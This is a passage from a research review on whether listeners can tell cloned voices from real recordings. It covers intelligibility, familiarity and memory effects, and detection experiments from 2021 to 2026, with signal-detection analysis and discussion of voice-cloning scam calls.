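Nobody knows why the clones were clearer. They lacked some of the tiny fluctuations in pitch and loudness found in natural voices, but the researchers couldn't adjust the commercial system to test whether that was the reason. In an interview for Across Acoustics' *How Intelligible Are Cloned Voices?*, Adank described finding the effect again in 40 listeners aged 45 to 65, and in a pilot with an open-source cloning system. In *Perceptual adaptation and transfer of learning for noise‑vocoded cloned and human voices*, clones kept a 13% advantage even after processing removed most of the fine detail from the sound.

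Only some voice clones are easier to understand than the speaker they copy, and those are not necessarily the most convincing. Shahidi, Topbas and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing text-to-speech voice cloning models for improved audiological speech assessment*, tested three open-source systems on one man's voice, with 73 listeners and other people talking in the background. Only one clone was significantly easier to understand than the man himself, and only by the equivalent of about 0.6 decibels of noise. Listeners were less likely to take that clone for him than to match two real recordings of him. The clone they most readily took for him was no easier to understand than he was.

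Even so, listeners would have some reason to take ease of understanding as a sign that they know a voice, because familiar voices are easier to understand. In *Voice Familiarization Training Improves Speech Intelligibility and Reduces Listening Effort*, the advantage for voices that listeners had trained on averaged 13.8%. Adank and Wang's clones had an advantage of similar size over the originals without any training. Their listeners didn't know that some of the voices were clones, and Adank reports that none of the 80 noticed. So, much like the people who couldn't read the flashed word, they experienced extra ease with no obvious cause.

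But Adank and Wang asked listeners how clear each voice was and how strong its accent was, not how familiar or trustworthy it seemed. The clones scored slightly higher on both measures, but listeners may have found them clear without feeling that they knew the speakers. General clarity could at most make a stranger's voice seem vaguely familiar, not make it sound like a particular person, such as the listener's daughter.

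For a mother to mistake a clone for her daughter, the clone has to resemble her daughter's voice, so the familiarity she feels comes from years of hearing her daughter speak. She is therefore more like the students who thought Sebastian Weisdorf was famous than like the people who saw the hidden flash.

### What the memory research predicts for cloned voices

Nobody seems to have tested the familiarity account on clones either. But together with the source-monitoring framework it leads to predictions that experimenters could check:

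- Context and expectation should make people readier to accept a clone. To people expecting a call from their son, his being on the line is the obvious explanation for a familiar voice. If Whittlesea and Williams are right, the voice may not even produce a special feeling of familiarity, because nothing about it is surprising.

- Knowing of another possible cause for the familiarity should make people less likely to accept a clone. Someone who has cloning in mind can credit the resemblance to software, just as people who could read the flashed word credited their ease to that. Those people overcorrected, so listeners who have heard a warning may also reject more real callers.

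- Distraction should interfere with checking more than with recognition. The students who listened to digits kept the feeling that they knew a name and lost the memory that would have corrected it. A caller who keeps someone busy or frightened could have the same effect.

- If ease alone can pass for acquaintance, an unusually clear clone of a stranger should seem more familiar than the stranger does. The effect should shrink when listeners know why the voice is so clear.

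- Knowing a voice well could help or hurt. Someone who has heard a voice for twenty years has more detail to compare with the clone, but the same twenty years give a good clone a stronger feeling of recognition to set off. The theories don't settle which effect is larger, and the answer may depend on how good the clone is and how long it talks.

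## Can listeners tell synthetic speech from recorded speech?

Most listening experiments ask people to judge whether a voice is real, and most use strangers' voices, so they can't show whether a mother would recognize a clone of her daughter's voice as fake. Listeners judge from the sound alone, without a caller's story or any memory of the speaker. But the experimenters usually tell them that some of the voices are synthetic, which gives them an advantage over someone answering the phone.

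### Experiments from 2021 to 2024

Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, turned the test into an online game. Players heard one clip at a time, which they could replay as often as they liked, and chose "authentic" or "fake" before seeing the right answer. The 472 people who played at least ten rounds made 14,912 judgments.

About half the clips were real recordings, and the rest were fakes from 13 systems. Players spotted the fakes from one voice conversion system more than 99% of the time. They were right only 50% to 60% of the time with two text-to-speech systems, which used the neural networks Tacotron 2 and WaveNet. Players who rated themselves as computer experts did no better than the rest.

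Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played clips to 529 people in either English or Mandarin. In each language, one woman recorded all the real clips, and text-to-speech software trained on her recordings produced the fakes. Listeners who heard the clips one at a time correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real recordings, a d′ of about 1.07. Language made no significant difference, and people who replayed the clips more often did no better.

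The other listeners heard the real and synthetic versions of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time. Pairs are easier even for someone with the same sensitivity (d′), because the listener only has to choose the more suspicious version, not decide how suspicious a single recording must sound to be called fake. In signal detection theory, the expected score is the proportion of a standard bell curve below d′/√2, which here is 78%. Listeners did better than that, perhaps because the real version showed them how the woman normally said those words. Someone answering a phone call hears only one voice and can't make this comparison.

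The fake clips did differ audibly from the real ones. When Mai and colleagues averaged many people's answers to each clip, a randomly chosen fake was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen real recording about 95% of the time. Individual listeners did much worse because they didn't notice the differences reliably.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump from invented ones performed by voice actors. People judged 57% of the speeches correctly from a transcript alone and 81% with the audio. In a later experiment, which replaced the actors with text-to-speech software trained on the two presidents' voices, accuracy on audio was only 65%.

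Those two experiments also differed in that people in the first one learned the right answer after each speech. But another experiment compared voice actors and software directly, in videos with sound. People spotted 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one. When nobody mentioned fakes, people expressed suspicion about only 13% of the synthetic audio clips.

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined results from 56 papers on images, text, video and audio. Average accuracy for audio was 62%. But that average comes from eight results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 83%, so it is a poor guide to how well people would do against any particular system.

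### Clones against recordings

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports three experiments, run in October 2024 with 50 listeners each. They tested whether synthetic voices had become "hyperrealistic", like some synthetic faces, which people judge to be human more often than photographs of real people. The researchers took recordings of 40 speakers, cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, and added 40 generic ElevenLabs voices that matched the speakers in sex and accent but imitated nobody. Each voice spoke one sentence. The table gives the share of each kind of voice that listeners judged human.

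| What listeners heard | Real recordings | Voice clones | Generic synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings and generic voices | 81% | – | 41% |
| Recordings and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could often tell that the generic voices were synthetic, but they could barely tell the clones from the recordings. Their average d′ for clones was 0.10 in the second experiment and 0.13 in the third. The published d′ of 2.93 for generic voices in the third experiment doesn't fit the percentages, which imply a value nearer 0.9. Some clones were rated more real than the speakers they copied, but the clones were not hyperrealistic on average.

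Listeners heard the same 40 real recordings every time, but judged 81% of them human when the other clips were generic voices and only 62% when the others were clones. How real a recording sounds depends on what people hear alongside it. Listeners who expect some fakes but can't tell which clips they are will call some real recordings fake.

The way the researchers prepared the clips favored the clones. They made each clone from about four minutes of speech and regenerated any sentence with an obvious flaw. They also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, including the real ones. A fraudster could prepare a clone as carefully, but a real phone call would still include the caller's breaths.

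In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the same recordings and clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. The participants also judged 20 photographs of real people and 20 synthetic faces, so the researchers could test whether people who are good at spotting fake faces are also good at spotting fake voices.

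People were right about 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices, with an average d′ of 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. Skill with faces accounted for only about 2% of the variation in skill with voices, and the link fell just short of statistical significance. Hardly anyone did the voice task well, so there was little skill for the face scores to predict, and a shared ability might still show up with easier clips. Participants' confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy on faces but not on voices.

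In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners correctly identified 37.5% of 16 clips as synthetic or recorded, below the 50% expected from guessing. The clips used openings written for four scam calls, including one about bank fraud and one about a lottery. Two men recorded them, each in a calm and an urgent version, and two stock synthetic voices delivered the same lines. The nine listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes did about as badly as the others.

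But listeners could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who said "unsure" to a quarter of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would average 37.5%. The researchers put d′ at about zero, as guessing would produce, so the low score doesn't mean that listeners systematically took machines for people and people for machines. The experiment was also small, and its synthetic voices were not clones of anyone. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), listeners could call a clip partly synthetic, and their pooled answers identified none of the five fully synthetic clips as fully synthetic.

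### Have listeners only become more suspicious?

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated the 2021 game with newer software. It is the largest experiment of its kind, with 1,768 people making 35,532 judgments about real recordings and fakes from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Players again learned the right answer after every round.

Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in 2021. But they recognised 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people still hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as they did in 2021, but have become more suspicious of all speech. They warn that the main danger may be a loss of trust in genuine recordings, including those that courts and journalists rely on.

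The formulas for d′ and c can test this reading. In 2021 the hit rate H was 0.729 and the false-alarm rate F was 0.273, which gives a d′ of 1.21 and a c of almost exactly 0. In 2026 H was 0.712 and F was 0.359, so the two measures become:

d′ = z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92

c = −½[z(0.712) + z(0.359)] = −½(0.56 − 0.36) = −0.10

Players leaned slightly towards "fake" in 2026, but they were also worse at telling fakes from recordings. If only their suspicion had changed, they would have called more real recordings fake and caught more of the fakes. At the 2021 level of sensitivity (d′), players who called 35.9% of the real recordings fake should have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71.2%. The share of fakes they caught looks steady because the extra suspicion made up for most of the loss in sensitivity.

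Müller and Choong point out that the steady average also hides large differences between kinds of system. The table gives scores for five kinds, with each d′ calculated from the same false-alarm rate of 35.9%.

| Source of the fakes in 2026 | Fakes that players spotted | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Systems that continue speech as a language model continues text | 65.9% | 0.77 |
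| Older systems of the Tacotron 2 type | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Systems that turn random noise into speech step by step | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| ASVspoof 5, a public set of fakes for testing detectors | 85.9% | 1.44 |

The commercial services were the hardest to detect, and they are also among the easiest for a fraudster to use.

All these d′ values are rough because they come from totals over all players, and pooling people with different thresholds for calling a clip fake lowers d′. If those thresholds varied more among players in 2026, that could explain part of the drop, even if no player had become worse at telling fakes from recordings. The game also presented fakes from the hardest systems more often, so the score on fakes depends partly on which systems had fooled earlier players.

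The players chose to take part, and the 2026 players had less practice. Müller and colleagues excluded anyone who played fewer than ten rounds in 2021, but Müller and Choong included everyone who played at least five in 2026. The average player made about 32 judgments in the 2021 game and 20 in the 2026 game. Players improve over the first rounds, so the difference in practice would lower the 2026 scores a little.

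The real recordings had changed as well. In 2026 they came from three collections, including the book readings that Mai and colleagues had used in English. Some real recordings sound odd or noisy, and the same listeners would raise more false alarms on a set with more of them.

The mix of clips may matter too. Müller and Choong meant half of them to be real, but their published averages work out only if about 65% of the judgments concerned fakes. Overall accuracy was 68.7%, closer to the 71.2% for fakes than to the 64.1% for real recordings, and the figures for separate groups of systems lead to the same estimate. Players who saw the right answer after every round could have noticed that most clips were fake, and it would then have been sensible to lean towards "fake".

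Groh and colleagues varied the share of fakes from 20% for some people to 80% for others, and gave no feedback. Compared with people given mostly real speeches, those given mostly fakes were more inclined to answer "real". They were about 7 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 6 points less accurate on fakes, perhaps because they assumed a more even mix. In the game, feedback would have corrected that assumption.

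Even if players did become more suspicious, they may not have lost trust in speech generally. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, the same recordings scored 19 points lower when listeners heard them among clones instead of generic voices, and better fakes in the 2026 game could have had the same effect. Other recent experiments show no general distrust, as listeners in the studies by Ivory and colleagues and by Barrington and colleagues leaned slightly towards "human". It's still worrying that players took more than a third of real recordings for fakes, but this is probably largely because fakes had become harder to tell from real speech.

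### What listeners listen for

Across experiments, people asked how they decided say they listen for breathing, pauses, hesitations, changes of pace and emotion. Bhatti and colleagues collected 315 comments and found that listeners treated small flaws, such as a caller faltering or saying "umm", as signs of a human, while very smooth or crisp voices seemed artificial. In a study by Mai and colleagues, people who heard English mentioned breathing more often, and those who heard Mandarin mentioned rhythm and fluency more often.

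These cues were more useful when synthetic speech still sounded mechanical. A cue only helps while it is more common in one kind of speech than in the other, and software can now produce most of the signs that people associate with humans. Bhatti and colleagues typed "uh", "um" and small repetitions into their scripts and adjusted the urgency through the speech service's settings. Listeners often took the results for spontaneous speech.

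Plenty of real speech also lacks these signs. Several of the men's recordings in that experiment were monotone, and listeners mistook them for synthetic speech. People hesitate less when reading aloud than in conversation, and an editor can remove the breaths from a recording. Mai and colleagues found that listeners mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether their answers were right or wrong.

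Listeners' judgments depend partly on features unrelated to how a voice was made. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, British listeners were more likely to judge a voice human if it had a British accent rather than an American one.

Ivory and colleagues asked participants how much they had relied on each of eight features. People who relied more on inflection judged more voices to be human, but they weren't right more often. Those who relied more on breathing were slightly more accurate, which is puzzling because the clips came from the set whose makers had edited out the breaths. The researchers tested 16 such links for voices, so one or two could easily look significant by chance.

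Listeners can use cues to synthetic speech more easily when they have a real recording to compare. For *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), three annotators heard real clips next to synthetic versions of the same words from Qwen3-TTS. All three noticed that only the real clips had background sounds, such as other people talking or the beeps in air-traffic radio, and that the clones kept a steadier pace than real speakers. Two mentioned missing breaths and microphone noise, and two heard flatter emotion. But anyone can play background noise behind a clone, and a listener on the phone can't hear how the real person would have said the same sentence.

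### Practice, feedback and training

In the 2021 game, players who completed at least 20 rounds improved from 67% accuracy in the first ten rounds to 80%, and then stopped improving. The gain was smaller in 2026, from 67% over the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15, and accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. Part of that gain may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 were still playing at round 50.

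Feedback seems to account for much of the improvement listeners make with practice. Listeners in Mai and colleagues' study got no feedback and did no better on their last clips than on their first. In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, where people learned the right answer after each speech, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per speech, or about 4 points over all 32. Two of their experiments without feedback found no significant improvement, although another found a small one. Outside the laboratory, people seldom get feedback, because someone who mistakes a clone for a friend may never find out.

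Hearing labelled examples helps listeners a little. Mai and colleagues played half of their listeners five labelled fakes before the test, which raised confidence-weighted accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Sun and colleagues describe a short course that taught undergraduates to listen for pitch, pauses, breaths and the small bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". Afterwards the students gave fewer "unsure" answers and correctly judged more of the clips they had been unsure about. The review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports mixed results for such training across images, video and audio.

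Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, also recorded their listeners' brain activity. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences. A third were real recordings of three speakers, a third were clones made from short samples, and a third were better clones made by software that had trained further on each speaker's recording of a story. The listeners then spent 12 minutes hearing nine stories labelled "human" or "AI", and judged another 297 sentences.

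After the training, listeners were hardly better at telling synthetic speech from recorded speech. Their overall sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.38 to 0.54, just short of statistical significance, and for the better clones it rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The clearer change was that they answered "AI" more readily. Two-thirds of the training stories were labelled "AI", so listeners may have learned only that most of the voices were synthetic. Whatever the cause, the shift fits the prediction from memory research that a warning may make people reject more real callers.

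Yang and colleagues also used scalp electrodes to estimate how brain responses followed the rise and fall of loudness in the speech. Before the training, the responses to the three kinds of speech did not differ significantly. Afterwards, they differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds after a change in the sound. The loudness of the real voices fluctuated more strongly than that of the clones at rates of roughly 5 to 12 times a second, so there was a difference for the brain to detect. Yang and colleagues suggest that the hearing system had begun to register differences that the listeners couldn't yet use.

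The evidence for this is thin. Two other analyses of the same brain recordings found no difference between real and synthetic speech, including one that used a program to try to tell the two apart from the pattern across all the electrodes. The researchers also analysed the sessions before and after training separately, which doesn't directly test whether the responses changed. Every participant was trained, so the 297 sentences they had already heard might have been enough to produce the effect without the training. If the change is real, longer training might teach people to use it to recognise synthetic speech, at least from the software they trained on.

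## Does a clone pass as one particular person, and does knowing that person help?

A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice needs the mother to recognize her daughter, not just to hear a human voice. A stock synthetic voice may sound entirely human and resemble nobody, while members of the House recognized Jennifer Wexton's voice even though they knew a machine was producing it. Experimenters usually test likeness by playing pairs of recordings and asking whether one person spoke both. Most of their listeners have never met the speaker, but the people who get calls like Deborah Del Mastro's usually know the person being imitated very well.

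### How people recognise a voice

A person sounds different when reading aloud, calling across a street or just waking up, so anyone comparing two recordings has to work out which differences come from the occasion and which from the speaker. Listeners who don't know the voice tend to attribute the differences to a change of speaker. Lavan, Burston and Garrido (2019) found that the natural variation in one person's speech can lead such listeners to hear several people. Tang and Groh, who review this research, report that the bias shrinks when listeners know the voice.

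People match strangers' voices by comparing surface features such as pitch and timbre, but they draw on long-term memory to recognise a known voice. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* describes patients with brain lesions who had lost one of these abilities and kept the other. A person who is poor at matching strangers' voices in a laboratory may therefore be good at recognising a brother's voice.

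What people remember about a voice they know is less clear. One hypothesis is that they store something like an average of how it has sounded each time they heard it, so a new utterance sounds like the person if it is close enough to that average. *Familiarity and Voice Representation* tested this hypothesis with vowels blended from several utterances.

Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) found that people identify personally familiar voices very accurately. Recognition is less reliable for people known only slightly, as *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out, and a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to a partner or close friend. *A Model for Person Perception from Familiar and Unfamiliar Voices* (Lavan and McGettigan, 2023) reports that listeners identify famous voices better from longer recordings, and recognise known voices less well when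 an experimenter filters the sound or the speaker disguises their voice.

### Why a voice is not a fingerprint

US federal law lists a "voice print" as an example of unique biometric data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, trace the idea to the sound spectrograph, a Bell Telephone Laboratories machine that drew speech as a pattern of energy across time and frequency. In 1944 two researchers at the laboratories wrote a classified report on using these drawings to identify enemy radio operators. They warned that the same speaker could produce different patterns on different occasions.

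Lawrence Kersta, who promoted the method publicly in 1962, was less cautious. He compared drawings of the same ten common words by eye and reported 99.65% correct identifications. But in his tests the right speaker was always among the candidates. In a much larger study in 1972, 29 trained examiners made 34,996 comparisons. Under conditions meant to resemble police work, they matched the wrong person about 6% of the time and ruled out the right one about 13% of the time. The US National Research Council concluded in 1979 that neither theory nor representative data supported the method's assumptions about how much one voice varies and how much different voices overlap.

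Unlike a fingerprint, which stays much the same for decades, a person's voice can change from one sentence to the next. Emotion, stress, tiredness, illness, background noise and the person being spoken to all affect its pitch, loudness, timing and quality. Parents, for example, raise their pitch and vary it more when they talk to babies. Voices also change over the years. In Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, her vowels moved towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s.

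All this makes a cloned voice somewhat easier to accept as genuine. People who know a voice have to allow for changes in it, or they would fail to recognise a friend with a cold. A daughter sobbing on the phone would sound unlike her everyday self, and a mother who allows for that will also allow for some of the flaws in a copy.

If anything, a cloned voice sounds more consistent from one clip to the next than a real one. When Barrington and colleagues played listeners two different sentences from clones of one speaker, at least three-quarters of the listeners answered "same person" every time. Only 59% did so for every pair of real clips from one speaker.

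### Strangers comparing a clone with its source

Those answers come from the half of the study that dealt with identity. The researchers played 304 listeners pairs of short clips with different words and asked, without mentioning AI, whether one person had spoken both. The median listener answered "same" for all the pairs of real clips from one person, 83% of the pairs in which one clip was a clone, and 11% of the pairs from two different people. The researchers had paired different people whose voices software rated as similar.

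A clone passed as its source about 80% of the time. A separate group, asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated, recognized only about 60% of the clones as AI-generated. The two findings are compatible because a voice can closely resemble someone's and still sound slightly mechanical.

Clones passed less often in tests with VIPBench, a collection Tang and Groh built from recordings of 100 American public figures. In each trial, listeners heard a real recording of a speaker, a beep and then a second recording.

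| Second recording | Pairs | Answers of "same speaker" |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same real recording | 100 | 91% |
| The same person, recorded on another occasion | 400 | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 400 | 59% |
| A different person of the same sex, similar age and accent group | 400 | 26% |
| A clone of that different person | 400 | 27% |

The difference between 80% and 59% probably comes mainly from the choice of real recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers each answered 32 prompts through one web application, apparently in one sitting, with the same microphone, room and mood. Each clone came from the speaker's first two answers, so it shared all of these conditions with the real clips. The nearest equivalent in VIPBench is two parts of one recording, which listeners matched 91% of the time. Tang and Groh, by contrast, made each clone from an interview or podcast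 recorded on a different occasion from the recording that listeners compared it with.

Other differences make the figures harder to compare. The 83% is a median over listeners, and the 59% is an average over pairs. Barrington and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check. Tang and Groh excluded nobody, and their ten most active listeners gave 30% of the answers. The clones came from different commercial services, ElevenLabs in the first study and Cartesia in the second.

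The higher pass rate in the earlier study seems to owe more to an easier comparison than to better clones. In VIPBench, the odds of answering "same" (the probability of that answer divided by the probability of not giving it) were 0.69/0.31 = 2.2 for real recordings from two occasions and 0.59/0.41 = 1.4 for clones, so the odds for clones were about 65% of those for real recordings. In Barrington and colleagues' statistical model, the odds for clones were about 37% of those for real pairs. The two percentages were calculated differently, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

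VIPBench's ten-point gap between clones and real recordings is the cleaner measure of cloning's effect, because Tang and Groh made each clone from the same recording that listeners heard in the matching real pair. Anything unusual about the speaker's voice that day could therefore affect both. But the clone spoke different words, a sentence taken from a podcast transcript, so part of the gap may come from the wording.

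The clones' ten-point loss is modest, less than half the 22 points a real speaker lost when the clip came from a different occasion rather than another part of the same recording. Real recordings of the same person scored 43 points higher than those of a similar person, so a clone that loses ten points is still about three-quarters of the way from a soundalike to the speaker. Clones of the wrong person did no better than real recordings of the wrong person, so the clones' success wasn't due to the software making everyone sound alike.

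Listeners who answered "different" to a clone hadn't necessarily caught it, because nobody had asked them whether a voice was synthetic.

The average also includes both good and bad copies. For 26% of the clones, most listeners answered "different", and for another 16% the vote was tied. Only about ten people judged each clone, so some of this variation is chance, but some probably reflects real differences between the clones. A fraudster with a recording of the victim's relative can generate several versions and pick the one that sounds best.

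Likeness also seems to come in degrees. Tang and Groh blended clones of two speakers in different proportions. Listeners answered "same" for 24% of the blends with at most a tenth of the reference speaker, 37% of those with about half, and 50% of those with more than nine-tenths, compared with 55% of the unblended clones made for this test. The answers didn't switch suddenly from one person to another at any proportion, at least when averaged over many listeners and speakers.

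In the identity experiment by Barrington and colleagues, longer clips made listeners more likely to answer "same", although this estimate pooled real pairs with pairs that included a clone. In the experiment on whether a voice was real, longer clips made listeners more accurate. A longer clip may strengthen the impression of who is speaking while giving more signs that software produced the speech. If so, a longer clip could more easily fool someone who is only trying to identify the speaker.

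### What friends and followers notice

The best evidence that knowing someone changes how their clone sounds comes from Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*. They recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adult friends. Forty-seven of these friends rated recordings and clones of themselves and of their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices.

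The friends rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Both groups heard the same voices, so the quality of the clones can't explain why their ratings differed. The researchers suggest that the software smooths accents and speaking styles towards a norm that people like. Friends may notice what the smoothing removed, while strangers hear only a pleasant voice. Consistent with this, clones that seemed closer to the original speaker got higher ratings on all four scales.

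However, the friends were rating their impressions, not deciding whether their friend had really spoken. Somebody can notice that a friend's voice is a little less warm than usual and blame a bad day. The finding is evidence that friends hear a difference, which is necessary but not sufficient for catching a clone.

Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave cloned voices to animated characters. Seventeen German students heard a character speak for about 14 seconds with a clone of their own lecturer's voice, and 65 people from online communities heard about 43 seconds of a clone of a content creator they followed. To show that they knew the creator, the followers had to give the creator's real name and stage name and to have watched or heard something by that person in the past three months.

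In their written comments, the followers often recognised the creator but also pointed out where the voice differed from the original. They described the unfamiliar control voice as natural or pleasant in five comments, and the familiar voice in only one. The control voice was also a clone, so the followers seem to have judged the familiar voice more strictly.

Recognition did not make the followers see the character as the creator. Kuch and colleagues asked people to rate the familiar person from memory and then the character, to see whether the familiar voice brought the two ratings closer. It did so on two of seven scales for the students (likability and agreeableness) and on one of eight for the followers (extraversion). With eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result by luck is about one in three.

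Listeners had an easier task in this experiment than they would on a phone call. The characters' faces were stiff, which drew complaints whichever voice the characters spoke with. The cloning systems were also open ones published in 2023 and 2024, so the followers may have had more flaws to notice than they would in a current commercial clone.

### Does knowing the voice help people catch the clone?

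Listeners can notice that a voice sounds different without concluding that it is fake, and the few experiments that asked whether a voice was fake give mixed results. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 28 Spanish speakers judged 80 clips as natural or artificial. The clips included interviews with ten Spanish celebrities and ElevenLabs clones of them saying the same words. For these clips, the listeners also said whether they knew the voice. They correctly judged 76.7% of the clips with voices they knew and 73.9% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

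Twenty-eight people judging 20 clips can give at most 560 answers. Even if half of them concerned known voices and all were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points either way. The data would fit anything from a small loss to a gain of ten points.

The experiment may also have missed a benefit of knowing the speaker, because it relied on listeners to report which voices they knew. If a clone was so poor that a listener didn't recognise a celebrity she knew, she would presumably have said she didn't know the voice. If she also judged the clip artificial, the experiment would have counted her correct answer as one about a stranger.

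An earlier study found a large benefit from knowing the speaker. According to López-Jareño and colleagues, Wenger and colleagues (2021) surveyed 200 people, who could tell artificial voices from real ones about 50% of the time when the speaker was unfamiliar and about 80% of the time when the speaker was familiar. The newer result may differ because cloning software in 2021 made less accurate copies, and only people who knew the speaker could notice the flaws.

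But people did much worse with another familiar speaker. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and judged it correctly only 37% of the time. That score covers only clones, so it could reflect a strong tendency to answer "real".

Preliminary results from Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, suggest that familiarity with a speaker can make clones harder to detect. In an account for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, she reported that 120 participants correctly identified 63% of AI-generated clips of Donald Trump and about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a presenter of technology videos with a much smaller following.

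Participants' comments suggest why. Many disliked Trump, and one who called the speaker an "idiot" concluded from this that it must really be him. That listener was judging whether the clip fitted what he knew of Trump rather than whether the sound was synthetic. The people who forgot who had made medical statements and then credited them to a doctor used the same kind of shortcut.

The comparison rests on two speakers, who differ in far more than fame. Trump has a distinctive way of talking that may be easier to imitate convincingly, and there are far more recordings of him to copy. McVean's figures also don't show that people who know a voice are worse at hearing what is wrong with a clone. In signal detection theory, the share of clones that a listener catches, H, depends on both sensitivity and response bias:

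z(H) = d′/2 − c

Suppose that a listener who barely knows a speaker has a d′ of 1.23 and no bias, so he catches 73% of the clones and wrongly doubts 27% of the real recordings. A second listener knows the speaker well and hears the flaws better, with a d′ of 1.6, but she recognises the voice so readily that she leans towards "real", with a c of 0.47. Her z(H) is 0.8 − 0.47 = 0.33, so she catches only 63% of the clones. But she wrongly doubts just 10% of the real recordings, so with equal numbers of clones and real recordings she would be right 76% of the time, against his 73%.

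These listeners are invented, but they match McVean's two percentages, and they show how friends could be better than strangers at telling clones from genuine recordings and still fall for more clones. The second listener's trust would usually serve her well, because nearly every call from a familiar voice is real, but it would fail her when a fraudster called. Testing whether real listeners behave like this would require their answers to both genuine recordings and clones, separately for voices they know and voices they don't.

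VIPBench could supply part of the answer. In each trial, Tang and Groh asked listeners who the first speaker was, with a choice of four names or "I don't know", and counted the speaker as familiar if they chose the right name. By this test, listeners knew the speaker in about a fifth of trials, though some of the right answers will have been guesses. The appendix compares how well speech software predicts people's answers for familiar and unfamiliar speakers, but it doesn't give the rate at which listeners accepted clones in either case.

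But Tang and Groh have published every judgment with its familiarity label, so anyone could work this out. Between 740 and 900 of the judgments on clones of the right person should be about speakers the listener had named, more than all the answers in López-Jareño and colleagues' test of familiarity. The first recording was always real, so a poor clone could not have led listeners to report that they didn't know the speaker.

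Even so, the calculation would apply only to celebrities, because VIPBench includes no private individuals, such as listeners' partners or relatives. The University of York has announced another study of a famous voice, in which the public will compare Michael Caine's licensed AI replica with his recordings (*Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026)). McVean plans to study the voices of family and friends later. People know celebrities mostly from performances and seldom hear them tired, cross or half asleep, so a parent's knowledge of a child's voice is probably richer and more useful for spotting a clone.

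### Recognising a voice without expecting it

People can also fail to recognise a clone of their own voice. In *Your Robot, My Voice* (Kuch, Heisler and colleagues, 2025), participants interacted with an android that used three voices, one of them cloned from the participant's own. Most didn't immediately recognise the clone, but most could pick it out after learning that one of the voices was based on theirs.

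A person's own voice is an odd case, because people usually hear it partly through the bones of the head, and many find recordings of themselves strange. *VoiceMorph* (Shimizu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used cloned and blended voices to look for the point at which people stop recognising themselves, though with only 21 participants. Even so, the robot experiment fits the memory accounts well. People don't expect an android to speak in their own voice, just as they don't expect to see their butcher on a bus. Once the participants had a reason to look for themselves, the resemblance was enough for them to recognise the voice.

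In a kidnapping call, by contrast, the listener is told whose voice it is before hearing it. The man who phoned Deborah Del Mastro first said that he had her daughter, so she needed only a voice that fitted. A clone too rough for her to recognise unprompted might have been good enough to convince her once she expected her daughter. Nobody seems to have tested this with voices that listeners know from their own lives.

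The memory accounts left open whether knowing a voice for a long time would help or hurt a listener, and there is some evidence for each. Friends and followers noticed differences that strangers missed or even liked, while McVean's participants used what they knew of a famous man as a reason to believe his clone was genuine. The evidence that familiarity helps is stronger, because Rosi and colleagues had both friends and strangers rate each voice, whereas McVean compared only two speakers. But the benefit appeared in ratings and comments, and it nearly disappeared when López-Jareño and colleagues asked listeners to decide what was real.

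The balance probably also depends on how much of the voice the listener hears. López-Jareño and colleagues' clips lasted about ten seconds, and the listeners were supposed to wear headphones in a quiet room. A phone line carries only part of the sound. A caller can also limit the cloned voice to a sob and a few words, which leaves even a mother little besides the timbre to judge by.

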